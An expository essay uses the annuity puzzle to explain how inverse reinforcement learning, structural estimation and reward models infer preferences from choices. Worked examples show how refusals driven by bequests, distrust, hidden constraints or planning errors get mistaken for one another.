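# What the annuity puzzle teaches about inferring human preferences from choices

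## Life annuities, reverse mortgages and why low demand is a puzzle

A life annuity is a contract that turns a lump sum into an income for as long as the buyer lives. For example, a retiree gives an insurer $100,000, and the insurer pays the retiree every month until the retiree dies. Standard economic models of saving predict that most retirees would want such a contract, but few buy one. Economists call this gap the annuity puzzle and have worked on it for about sixty years.

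The puzzle matters outside the study of pensions because it is a hard case of a common problem, which is how to infer what people want from the choices they make. A retiree may turn down an annuity because they don't want one, because of an obstacle that nobody recorded, or by mistake, and the refusal looks the same in each case. Computer scientists face this problem when they build systems that infer human preferences from behaviour. Economists have studied the annuity puzzle for decades, with good data on prices, products and mortality.

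### How pooling raises income

A small example shows where the benefit comes from. A retiree has wealth of 100 and will live for at most two periods. She is sure to live through the first and has a one-half chance of reaching the second. Money earns no interest, she has no wish to leave any behind, and her utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of a period's spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. She chooses spending c₁ and c₂ to maximize

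ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂

where the ½ is her chance of being alive to enjoy the second period. On her own, each unit she sets aside for later costs her one unit now, so c₁ + c₂ = 100. Her best plan is to spend 66.7 and keep 33.3. If she dies early, the 33.3 goes unspent.

Now suppose many retirees in her position each put 33.3 into a fund that pays only survivors. Half of them die, and each survivor collects 66.7. A unit of second-period spending now costs only half a unit today, so her constraint becomes c₁ + ½c₂ = 100, and she spends 66.7 in each period. Her utility rises by ½ ln 2. Without this annuity, she would need about 26% more wealth (a factor of the cube root of 2) to be as well off. The fund earns no return, so the whole gain comes from the money that the dead leave in it, which economists call the mortality credit.

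*The Annuity Puzzle Revisited* (Hershfield, Shu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a numerical example from a 1927 insurance textbook by Solomon Huebner, a professor at the Wharton School. A 65-year-old who has $20,000 but is afraid to spend the capital lives on $600 a year in interest. An annuity would pay $1,600 a year. Part of the extra $1,000 is the retiree's own capital, which the retiree could also draw down without an annuity. The rest comes from the capital of buyers who died sooner.

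Insurers pay out less than they collect, and the load is the share of a premium that buyers on average do not get back in benefits. *How Much Do People Value Annuities and Their Added Features?* (Arapakis and Wettstein, 2023) estimates that a $100,000 annuity starting at age 55 has payments with an expected value of $86,000, a load of 14%, based on the death rates of the whole population. But people who buy annuities tend to live longer than average, and insurers set their prices accordingly. *Annuities Turn Savings Into Income*, from UCLA Anderson Review, gives 1999 estimates that a typical 65-year-old could expect to get back 80 to 85 cents per dollar, while an actual buyer could expect more than 90. The same contract is a worse deal for someone with an ordinary life expectancy than for the typical buyer, and worse still for someone in poor health.

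Still, only a very large load would wipe out the gain. In the two-period example, a 14% load cuts second-period spending from 66.7 to 57.3, but the annuity is worth as much to the retiree as having about 20% more wealth. She would do as well by keeping the money herself only if the load were 50%.

### Yaari's result and what survives of it

*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) gives the general version of the example. It shows that a person should put all her wealth into annuities if she has no wish to leave money behind, is uncertain only about when she will die, and can buy annuities at an actuarially fair price (a load of zero). The result also assumes that she maximizes expected utility, that her lifetime utility is the sum of her utility in each period, and that markets are complete and have no transaction costs. Nobody meets all these conditions,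 so it is natural to suspect that the result depends on them.

Most of it turns out not to matter. Davidoff, Brown and Diamond, in *Annuities and Individual Welfare* (2005), compared assets in pairs. Take any ordinary asset, such as a one-year bond, and imagine a twin that pays nothing if the holder dies within the year and pays somewhat more than the bond if she lives. Someone who places no value on money after her death prefers the twin. This holds however she discounts the future and whatever other risks she faces, and the price need not be fair: the twin only has to pay survivors more than the bond does, after costs. If markets are complete, meaning that people can buy a claim on spending at any date and in any circumstance, the absence of a bequest motive and that higher return are together enough for full annuitization. (A bequest motive is valuing the money one leaves at death, for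 its own sake or for the heirs'.)

The comparison assumes that the bond and its twin are equally easy to turn into cash, a weakness Davidoff and colleagues acknowledge. A real annuity is hard or impossible to sell back, which may matter a good deal to a retiree who suddenly needs to replace a roof. When markets are incomplete in this way, some annuitization remains optimal in a wide range of cases, but complete annuitization does not. Uninsured medical bills can make annuities more or less attractive, depending on when they arrive. A bill soon after the purchase comes when the buyer's money is locked up, whereas one late in life comes after years of higher income, some of which she could have saved. The calculations in *Annuities and Individual Welfare* show that even people whose ideal spending path looks very different from the income an annuity provides would prefer considerable annuitization.

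So the prediction to test, which is weaker than Yaari's, is that many retirees should annuitize a good part of their wealth. Economists observe that most buy no annuities.

### Reverse mortgages

A reverse mortgage is a loan to an older homeowner, secured by the home, that normally falls due when the owner dies, sells or moves out. The owner receives cash and stays in the house. She makes no monthly repayments, and interest adds to the debt until it is repaid from the sale of the house. For someone whose main asset is her home, the loan does part of what an annuity does for savings by letting her spend wealth that might otherwise outlast her. Few owners take one. Arapakis and Wettstein (2023), in *Longevity Risk*, think the high cost of selling a house or taking out such a loan largely explains why retirees don't spend their home equity, though they add that many households deliberately keep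 the house as a reserve. A house is also somewhere to live and something to leave to the children, so refusing a reverse mortgage is at least as hard to interpret as refusing an annuity.

### How many people buy

Total annuity sales obscure the low demand for life annuities. *LIMRA Says Americans Buy More Than $100 Billion of Annuities Every Quarter* (Terzo, 2026) reports that Americans bought a record $126.3 billion of annuities in the third quarter of 2026. Only $4.1 billion of that, about 3.2%, went into immediate life annuities, which take a single premium and start paying within a year. The law applies the word "annuity" to many savings products, most of which their owners use as investments. *U.S. Annuity Sales Reach $121.2 Billion in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026), a release from LIMRA, the insurance industry's research association, breaks down the previous quarter's sales by product.

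| Product | What the buyer gets | Sales, Q2 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate deferred | A set return during the saving period | $41.8bn | 34% |
| Fixed indexed | A return tied to a market index, with a cap | $30.6bn | 25% |
| Registered index-linked | A share in market growth with some protection against falls | $23.3bn | 19% |
| Traditional variable | The return on a portfolio of risky assets | $17.7bn | 15% |
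| Immediate life annuity | Lifetime income that starts at once | $4.1bn | 3% |
| Deferred income annuity | Lifetime income that starts at a later date | $1.3bn | 1% |

The 3% figure needs two qualifications. LIMRA counts money that customers move from one contract to another within the same company, so the total is not all new saving. Many of the investment products also offer an optional guarantee that lets the owner withdraw a certain amount each year for life, even after the account is empty. People who buy this option have some protection against outliving their savings, although Hershfield and colleagues note that many never use it. Sales of immediate annuities are also growing, and reached a record in the second quarter, 15% above the year before, but they remain a very small part of the market.

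Even among people who do buy immediate annuities, at least 60% choose a refund feature, according to Hershfield and colleagues. *The Annuity Puzzle and an Outline of Its Solution* (2019) describes the two usual forms. With a cash refund, the insurer pays the heirs whatever part of the purchase price the buyer had not yet received. With an instalment refund, the payments continue until they add up to the purchase price. Both forms reduce the money that buyers who die leave for the survivors. In the two-period example, a full refund would eliminate the gain, because the fund would return 33.3 to the heirs of each member who died and have only 33.3 left for each member who lived.

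### What people say and what they do

Many people seem to like the idea of a life annuity, which makes the low sales more puzzling. Arapakis and Wettstein used a survey of 1,216 Americans aged 55 to 95 with at least $100,000 in savings, not counting their homes. Each respondent chose between keeping $100,000 and exchanging it for a yearly payment for life. The survey then raised or lowered the payment to find the lowest amount the respondent would accept. About half of the men and half of the women would accept less than insurers were paying people of their age and sex in June 2023. Yet only about 12% of Americans with at least $100,000 in savings ever receive income from an annuity.

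To see whether sensible reasons could account for the difference, Arapakis and Wettstein also simulated male household heads who face medical costs, receive Social Security (the US public pension) and care to some degree about their heirs. In the model, about 95% of those with over $100,000 bought an annuity at 65, compared with 50% in the survey and 12% in practice. Arapakis and Wettstein attribute the gap between the survey and actual purchases to what psychologists call channel factors, which are the small practical tasks of finding out that the product exists, picking a provider, comparing contracts and signing one.

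That reading is plausible, but the survey cannot establish it, because distrust of insurers could produce the same gap as inconvenience. The hypothetical annuity came from no particular company, so respondents could accept it without trusting one. A real buyer has to believe that a named insurer will still be paying in thirty years, and Arapakis and Wettstein themselves list finding a trusted provider among the practical tasks. The "half" also depends on the question. In the same survey, 42% called a product that guarantees income for life very or extremely valuable, but when asked about owning an "annuity", 22% were very or extremely interested and another 14% said they already had one. Jackson National, an insurer, paid for the research.

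The 12% is no firmer, because the share of retirees with a life annuity ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on what one counts. The 12% is the share of people with over $100,000 to invest who receive annuity income at any point in their lives, and it comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. For older Americans of all wealth levels, the figure is about 10%. Asking people whether they own an annuity gives the 14% just mentioned, but some of them may be wrong about what they own. Hershfield and colleagues cite a finding that three-quarters of participants in workplace retirement plans believe their target-date funds, which are ordinary investment funds, guarantee an income. Estimates that count only voluntary purchases of immediate annuities run from 3 to 6% across developed economies. But Social Security is also a life annuity, indexed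 to inflation, and nearly every retired American worker has it.

### Is there still a puzzle?

Two literature reviews, from March and April 2026, came to different conclusions. The March review proposed to drop the aggregate puzzle, which compares sales of immediate annuities with Yaari's benchmark. It argues that Yaari's result rests on nine restrictive assumptions, none of which holds without qualification. Many current retirees are already 50 to 75% annuitized through public and employer pensions. Bequest motives, health costs and changes in life expectancy each lower predicted demand substantially, and together with other frictions they bring it down to roughly the observed level. The review leaves open which households would gain from buying more annuities.

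Hershfield and colleagues, writing in April, accept nearly all of these factors but deny that they are sufficient to explain low demand. Their main evidence is that people's choices shift with things that should be irrelevant to anyone weighing costs against benefits, such as the wording of the offer or which option is the default. They also cite surveys in which many older Americans regret not having bought an annuity. On this basis, they recommend ways to raise take-up. Some of them have declared ties to the industry. Hershfield has received research support and consulting fees from Prudential Financial, and Brown is a paid trustee of TIAA, which provides annuities. These ties are a reason to scrutinize the inference from "people choose inconsistently" to "more people should buy", though they have no bearing on the sales figures.

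The March review has the stronger argument about the benchmark, because full annuitization has not been a serious target since Davidoff, Brown and Diamond. But a model can reproduce low demand without showing that retirees are wise to refuse annuities. For example, the March review includes narrow framing, in which the retiree judges the annuity in isolation, as a gamble she loses by dying early. Predicted demand then falls to zero, though the result is sensitive to the point from which she measures her losses. Even if this describes her accurately, she may be worse off for refusing. *How Do Financial and Longevity Literacy Affect Annuity Demand?* (Brown, 2026) makes the related point that the extended models explain low demand only to the extent that people can optimize over a complicated set of risks, and that limited literacy about money and lifespans restricts how far their choices reveal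 their preferences. Another difficulty is that models with similar ingredients can predict that almost no one buys an annuity or, as in the simulation above, that 95% do. The level of demand alone will not show which model is right.

Four explanations of the refusals remain. Retirees may wish to leave money to others, and an annuity raises their income by shrinking their estate. They may face a constraint that the observer cannot see, such as a pension that already covers their needs or a possible nursing-home bill that they could not pay with money locked in an annuity. They may doubt that the insurer will keep paying for decades. Or they may misjudge how long they will live or misunderstand the contract, and would buy an annuity if they were better informed.

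## How machines and economists infer preferences from choices

Each of these explanations concerns a different part of a retiree's decision: what she values, what she expects, what she is free to do, or how she reasons. To infer one part from her behaviour, a researcher has to assume something about the others. Computer scientists and economists make these assumptions within the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process.

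### A retirement as a decision process

In a Markov decision process, a person in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′, which depends partly on chance. A retiree's state might be her age, health and wealth. She chooses how much to spend this year and whether to save the rest or buy an annuity. The reward measures how much she values what happens that year, such as her spending or, in the year she dies, the money she leaves. Her beliefs are the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) she assigns to each possible next state, for example that she survives the year or that the insurer pays. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about her past that still matters. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards.

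The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is its reward now plus the discounted value of what she expects to follow. A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest Q. But two people of the same age, health and wealth often choose differently, and a model in which everyone takes the best action gives one of those choices a probability of zero. Most researchers therefore use the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely but not certain:

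π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over every action a′ available to her in that state. σ sets how random her choices are. As σ approaches zero, she takes the best action every time, and as it grows, all her actions become equally likely. In the earlier two-period example, joining the fund was worth ½ ln 2, about 0.35, more than keeping the money. The softmax rule predicts that 59% of such retirees join if σ is 1 and 97% if σ is 0.1.

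Her later choices will be partly random too, and Q has to allow for that:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

The first sum runs over possible next states and the second over actions. V(s) is the value of being in state s before she chooses, a smoothed version of the highest Q available there. The two lines form the soft Bellman equation. Q and V depend on each other, but Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that one can start from any guess for Q and reach the single solution by repeatedly computing the right-hand side and feeding the result back in. Each round cuts the largest error to at most β times its previous size. For a retiree with a maximum age, one can instead work backwards from the last year.

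### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that finds good actions for a given reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem, recovering the reward from the actions. They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and found that a large set of rewards would fit it. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because no action is then better than any other. To choose among these rewards, they suggested favouring the one that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives.

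That works poorly when people sometimes choose badly or care about things the data omit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used probabilities instead. They studied over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In their model, the probability of a route rises exponentially with its reward, which is a weighted sum of 22 features such as miles of interstate highway and the number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would match the average features of the drivers' trips. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, to avoid assuming preferences without evidence. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the trips and tested them on the rest. The predicted routes matched 79% of the distance the drivers covered, against 72% for a model in which drivers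 only minimize travel time.

The 2008 method handles chance only approximately. This matters little on a road network but a good deal for a retiree who may fall ill. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it is biased towards risk-seeking, and that a 2010 revision, maximum causal entropy, removes the bias and leads to the softmax rule and soft Bellman equation above. Applied to retirees, the procedure would go as follows:

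1. Choose some features, such as yearly spending (in logarithms) and money left at death, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them.
2. Guess the weights and solve the soft Bellman equation, which gives the probability of each action in each state.
3. Use these probabilities to simulate many retirements, and average the features over them.
4. Compare the averages with those of real retirees. Raise the weight of any feature that real retirees accumulate more of than simulated ones, and lower it in the opposite case.
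5. Go back to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when the averages match.

If real retirees die with more money than the simulated ones, the estimated weight on leaving bequests goes up, regardless of why the real retirees had money left.

### Structural estimation

Economists call their version of this "structural estimation", and they call models of repeated choices from a limited set of options "dynamic discrete choice" models. Rust published the basic method for these models in 1987, before IRL was developed. The economist starts by writing formulas for a person's rewards and beliefs that contain a few unknown numbers, such as how quickly extra spending loses its appeal or how much the person values leaving a bequest.

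The nested fixed point algorithm, which Rawat and Rust describe, then finds these numbers with two loops. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation using trial values. The outer loop computes the likelihood, the probability the model gives to all the recorded choices and changes of state, and adjusts the trial values to raise it. Solving the equation again for every trial is slow, so in 1993 Hotz and Miller instead estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data and used them to work out the values of actions. Where the likelihood is too hard to compute, economists can simulate a population of retirees and match selected statistics, such as median wealth at each age, to the data.

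When the reward is a weighted sum of features, maximizing the likelihood is equivalent to matching average features. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a weight is the gap between the feature's average in the data and its average under the model, so the likelihood peaks where the two match. Kang proves that once the two models use the same scale for randomness, a given reward and discount factor produce the same action values, choice probabilities, and distribution of observed histories in both.

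The models explain differently why choices look random. In the economist's model, the retiree always takes the action that is best for her, but her reward includes a taste for each action that she knows and the observer cannot see. If these tastes are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), her choices follow the softmax rule. Maximum-entropy IRL replaces the hidden tastes with an extra reward for mixing her actions, equal to σ times the entropy of her choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, although they cite work that derives the softmax rule, for a one-off choice, from the cost of gathering information. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses a softmax rule in which departures from the best action are mistakes, though it computes Q as if she would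 choose perfectly from then on.

Kang points out that no record of states and actions can distinguish hidden tastes from a preference for mixing. But the interpretation affects how the result should be used. Suppose the model predicts that 97% of retirees join the fund, and one retiree is among the 3% who stay out. Enrolling her against her will would make her worse off if the randomness comes from hidden tastes, because she had a good reason to stay out, but it would help her if the randomness comes from error.

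### Reward models

Both methods need a model of how actions lead to outcomes. A reward model needs only comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and video games, and asked which clip they preferred. A neural network learned to score the clips so that the scores predicted the answers:

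P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the 1952 Bradley-Terry model. Here r(A) is the total score of clip A, and only the difference between the two scores matters, as with chess ratings. The formula is the softmax rule with two options and σ equal to 1. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) identifies it as a binary logit, a standard economic model of a choice between two options. Researchers fit it by maximizing the likelihood of the answers.

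If 12% of people choose an annuity over a lump sum, the fitted model scores the annuity about 2.0 below the lump sum. But Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the same 12% implies a gap of about 2.5, so even a crude allowance for error changes the inferred preference.

The Bradley-Terry model also requires that a single set of scores fit all the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people differ from one another and that their preferences can form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A retiree might prefer an annuity to a bond and a bond to a savings account for the higher income, but prefer a savings account to an annuity because she can withdraw the money.

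Despite these problems, the formula is still standard. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the usual way to train chatbots. A language model reads a prompt and a response and produces a score at the end, and developers fit the scores to comparisons made by people, another language model, or both. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls maximum causal entropy the most popular approach to IRL. Larger applications now replace the hand-picked features with neural networks. Google Maps used IRL to fit a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application.

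A reward model leaves out more of the decision than IRL does. It scores the options directly, without separately representing what the person believes will result from them. When someone rejects an annuity, the annuity's score falls in the same way whether she distrusts the insurer or wants to leave money to her children.

### Four places for an explanation

In a full decision process, the explanations of the annuity puzzle belong in different places.

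| Why she refuses | Where it belongs | What a standard learner assumes |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to leave money | Reward | Nothing, since the reward is what it infers |
| She distrusts the insurer | Beliefs | Her probabilities are the true ones |
| A constraint that the data do not show | Available actions, or unseen states | The data include every option and every relevant fact |
| She makes a mistake | Planner | She chooses optimally or by a softmax rule |

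These explanations are sometimes hard to tell apart. A retiree who expects to die young may hold a false belief, or she may know of an illness that the data omit, which is an unseen state.

The assumptions in the last column are built into the methods. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an IRL algorithm generally must know the states and actions in advance, and that most algorithms assume one of three planners: the perfect one, Ramachandran and Amir's, or maximum causal entropy. As for beliefs, Ramachandran and Amir take the workings of the environment as given, while economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust add that methods that learn directly from recorded changes of state, without estimating p, implicitly make the same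 assumption.

Economists' models include hidden tastes that partly account for what the observer cannot see, but the standard model draws new ones each period. They therefore represent an unrecorded pension poorly, because a pension gives a retiree the same reason to refuse an annuity every year.

The reward is then the only part that can adjust, so errors in the other assumptions end up in the inferred reward. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a flexible reward in a travel model can absorb the effects of routes that were never available and of errors in the records.

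The two-period fund shows how this happens. With first-period spending held at 66.7 and σ at 0.1, the model predicts that 97% of retirees will join. Suppose only 12% do, which is about the share of better-off Americans who ever receive annuity income. The softmax rule then implies that joining is worth about 0.20 less than keeping the money (0.1 × ln(0.12/0.88)), whereas the model predicted 0.35 more. If the learner fits the difference with a reward for leaving the unspent 33.3 to heirs, which happens half the time, that reward must be about 1.09, as much as the retiree would gain from tripling her spending in one period.

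Now suppose that these retirees care nothing about heirs, but believe there is a 36% chance that the fund will fail and pay survivors a tenth of what they put in. Again, 12% join. Or suppose that they trust the fund completely, but only one in eight ever received an offer. Again, about 12% join. In both cases the learner wrongly infers the same strong wish to leave money. If the government guaranteed the fund, 97% of the distrustful retirees would join, but the learner would still predict 12%.

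The example is artificial, but Skalse and Abate prove more generally that even mild errors in the assumed probabilities or discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also cite work showing that a wrong list of available options can be catastrophic.

A researcher who knows the reward a person is pursuing can infer the person's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which economists assumed that servers want to win the game, and could then estimate what players believed about the success of different serves. Researchers cannot assume a retiree's reward in this way, so they need further assumptions, or evidence beyond her choice, to separate her values from her beliefs.

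## Why the same refusal fits several explanations

The learner in that example went wrong because it could adjust only the reward. More data would help for some retirees, but for others it would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Four retirees who refuse the same annuity

As before, a retiree has a one-half chance of reaching the second period (p = 0.5) and has set aside 33.3 for it. An insurer offers her an annuity that pays R = 1.8 for each unit she puts in if she reaches the second period, and nothing if she dies first. A fair annuity would pay 2, so the load is 10%. She chooses an amount A of the 33.3 to put in and keeps the rest as cash. If she lives, she can spend 33.3 + (R − 1)A. If she dies, she leaves 33.3 − A. The four retirees below all turn the offer down.

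The *giver* wants to leave money if she dies early, and values her estate at w times its logarithm. If she lives, she spends everything. She chooses A to maximize

p ln(33.3 + (R − 1)A) + (1 − p) w ln(33.3 − A)

The first small unit she annuitizes adds R − 1 to her spending if she lives and takes 1 from her estate if she dies. Both amounts start at 33.3, so the unit is worth buying only if p(R − 1) exceeds (1 − p)w, or

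R − 1 > w(1 − p)/p

Each further unit is worth less to her than the one before, so if she rejects the first, she buys none. If w is 2.25, the left-hand side is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 2.25, so she refuses.

The *regretter* doesn't want to leave a bequest. But when she thinks about dying early, she imagines her premium being wasted and counts this as a loss of w ln(33.3/(33.3 − A)), with the same w. She won't be alive to feel the loss, and on reflection she would agree that it shouldn't count, so counting it is a planning mistake and the loss is not part of her reward. The expression she maximizes differs from the giver's only by a constant, so the same inequality applies to her and she also refuses.

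The *doubter* wants no estate either, but she thinks the insurer will pay only with chance q. If it fails, she will live on her cash. She maximizes

p [q ln(33.3 + (R − 1)A) + (1 − q) ln(33.3 − A)]

and buys only if qR exceeds 1. With q = 0.5, qR is 0.9.

The *self-insurer* trusts the insurer completely, but she has a chance m of facing a bill for care in the second period that is due before the annuity pays, so she can pay it only with cash. Her formula is the doubter's with 1 − m in place of q, and she buys only if (1 − m)R exceeds 1. With m = 0.5, she also refuses.

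| Retiree | Buys only if | p = 0.5, R = 1.8 | p = 0.75, R = 1.8 | p = 0.5, R = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giver, w = 2.25 | R − 1 > w(1 − p)/p | Refuses (0.8 < 2.25) | Buys (0.8 > 0.75) | Refuses (1.1 < 2.25) |
| Regretter, w = 2.25 | R − 1 > w(1 − p)/p | Refuses (0.8 < 2.25) | Buys (0.8 > 0.75) | Refuses (1.1 < 2.25) |
| Doubter, q = 0.5 | qR > 1 | Refuses (0.9 < 1) | Refuses (0.9 < 1) | Buys (1.05 > 1) |
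| Self-insurer, m = 0.5 | (1 − m)R > 1 | Refuses (0.9 < 1) | Refuses (0.9 < 1) | Buys (1.05 > 1) |

In the middle case, a healthier retiree pays the same price as everyone else. Early death is less likely, so the estate matters less, and the giver and the regretter each buy a little (about 1.2 of the 33.3). Better health doesn't change what the doubter and the self-insurer buy, because everything they care about happens only if they live, so p cancels out. In the last case, a subsidized annuity pays more than the fair rate. The doubter and the self-insurer each put in about 1.5, but the giver and the regretter buy nothing.

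An observer who sees choices at several prices and states of health can therefore tell the giver from the doubter. But changes in price or health won't distinguish the giver from the regretter, who buy the same amount in every case, or the doubter from the self-insurer. These differences matter because persuading the regretter to buy an annuity would help her, while persuading the giver to buy one would defeat her purpose. Similarly, a government guarantee would persuade the doubter to buy but wouldn't change the self-insurer's choice. Telling these people apart takes other evidence, such as how each responds to that guarantee. Real data make this harder because a health shock usually changes a person's chance of survival and her risk of a care bill at the same time.

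Suppose a learner assumes sound planning, true beliefs and no care bills, and infers only the bequest weight w. The doubter's refusal at p = 0.75 implies a w of at least 2.4, but her purchase at R = 2.1 implies a w below 1.1. No bequest motive fits both choices, which is a sign that some assumption is false (with softmax choices, the sign would be a poor fit rather than a contradiction). The regretter's choices, however, fit w = 2.25 in all three cases, so the learner sees no sign of a false assumption, and each new observation strengthens its false conclusion that she wants to leave money.

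Pessimism about survival, a popular explanation for refusing annuities, does not by itself justify refusal in this example. Suppose a retiree wants no estate, trusts the insurer, faces no care bill, and believes that her chance of reaching the second period is 0.1. She maximizes 0.1 × ln(33.3 + (R − 1)A). The 0.1 only scales this expression, which rises with A as long as R is above 1, so she should annuitize all of her savings. If she could also choose how much to save, she would spend 90.9 in the first period and save only 9.1, but she would still put all of the 9.1 into the annuity. Pessimism can lead her to refuse when she has another reason to hold cash. A giver with a w of only 0.5 buys if she thinks her survival chance is 0.5, which makes her threshold 0.5, and refuses if she thinks it is 0.3, which raises the threshold to 1.17.

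### Many rewards for one pattern of choices

These four explanations differ in what the learner has to assume about beliefs, constraints and planning. The retiree's choices do not determine her reward even if the learner gets all of that right, meaning that she follows the softmax rule and the learner knows her discount factor, the true probabilities and exactly how often she takes each action in each state.

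Give every state s an arbitrary number h(s), and change the reward to

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Ng and colleagues described this change in 1999 and called it reward shaping. It adds to the retiree's reward when she moves into a state and subtracts an offsetting amount once she is there, so she has no reason to act differently. For example, let h be 5 in states where she holds her savings in cash and 0 elsewhere, with β = 0.9. Keeping her cash now adds 4.5 to her reward. Next year she loses 5 whatever she does, which is equivalent to losing 4.5 today, so the two cancel. A learner could conclude that she likes being about to have cash but dislikes having it, and still predict her choices perfectly.

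The learner's predictions stay perfect only while the environment stays the same. Suppose that next year a bank failure will freeze half of all savings accounts, and that h is 0 for a retiree with a frozen account. The shaped reward still adds 4.5 for keeping cash, but the expected charge falls to 2.25. With σ equal to 1, the learner now overstates the odds that she keeps her cash by a factor of more than nine. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards which fit the same behaviour can predict different behaviour once the probabilities change.

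Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom this leaves. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed choices. For example, a model with 30 ages, 10 levels of wealth and 3 levels of health has 900 states and, with two actions in each, 1,800 unknown rewards. The two choice probabilities in a state must add up to 1, so the data provide only 900 independent numbers. That leaves 900 unknowns free, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, and finds that shaping is the only ambiguity, apart from rewards in situations that practically never occur.

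One member of this family of rewards is easy to compute. The reward of each action is σ times the logarithm of how often people choose it. With σ = 1, if 12% of retirees buy an annuity, buying gets a reward of −2.12 and keeping the money gets −0.13. This always fits, because the exponentials of these rewards are the choice probabilities, which sum to 1. The value of every state, the logarithm of that sum, is then 0, so the future adds nothing to any action and the softmax rule returns the observed frequencies. Rawat and Rust use this estimator to show that a perfect fit is no evidence of having found the true reward. Under this reward, retirees care about the act of buying and not about the income, so the model predicts that 12% would still buy if annuities paid 10% more.

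Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume people are this short-sighted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small example of the resulting error, in which people rate states by what those states lead to, but the learner treats the ratings as rewards. The learner's behaviour ends up severely misaligned, and even slightly confusing means with ends can be enough to cause this. A retiree who holds cash in case she needs care values it as a means. A learner that treated cash as an end would keep hoarding it for her even after she had bought insurance against the cost of care.

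Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). In the model with 900 states, it supplies the 900 missing numbers. The choice probabilities give the differences in Q between actions, the known reward determines Q for one of them, and the soft Bellman equation then gives all the other rewards.

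It is sometimes credible to assume that one outcome has a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialized fiction, in which the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, however, the model fits the choices just as well, but the estimated rewards are false. In a model of retirement, the natural outcome to set to zero is what happens after death, which assumes that nobody cares about leaving money to heirs. If a retiree refuses annuities because she does care, the model has to attribute her refusals to something else, perhaps a dislike of annuities. It would then predict that she also dislikes an annuity that refunds the unused premium to her heirs, which may be just what she wants.

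The discount factor raises the same difficulty. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) credits Rust (1994) with showing that choices alone do not reveal it, and Magnac and Thesmar with showing that it cannot be separated from current rewards without restricting preferences. A retiree who cares little about next year's income can make the same choices as one who would get little benefit from it.

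Some predictions don't depend on which version of the reward is correct. Suppose the government pays a bonus for signing, retirees spend it at once, and the learner knows how much reward they get from it. The bonus doesn't change the probabilities of what happens next, so every shaped version of the reward predicts the same response. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of such "what if" questions can be answered even when the reward can't be identified. It is harder to predict how retirees would respond to a change in what the annuity pays, because that changes how much money buyers have later.

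### Watching people in more than one environment

Shaped rewards that predict the same choices in one environment can predict different choices in another, so a learner can narrow them down by observing choices in both. Cao and colleagues consider two people with the same reward but different discount factors or different probabilities. Each person's choices give a formula for the reward in terms of the unknown values of the states. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action. In the model with 900 states and two actions, that makes 1,800 equations in 1,800 unknowns, because each person has 900 state values. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward fits both people, apart from an added constant, which doesn't affect choices. If the environments are too alike, many rewards may fit. It is also possible that no reward fits, as when the learner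 looked for a bequest weight to explain the doubter.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two environments "differ enough". They stack the probabilities and discount factors of the two environments in a matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With n states, the rank must be 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35 every time, as required.

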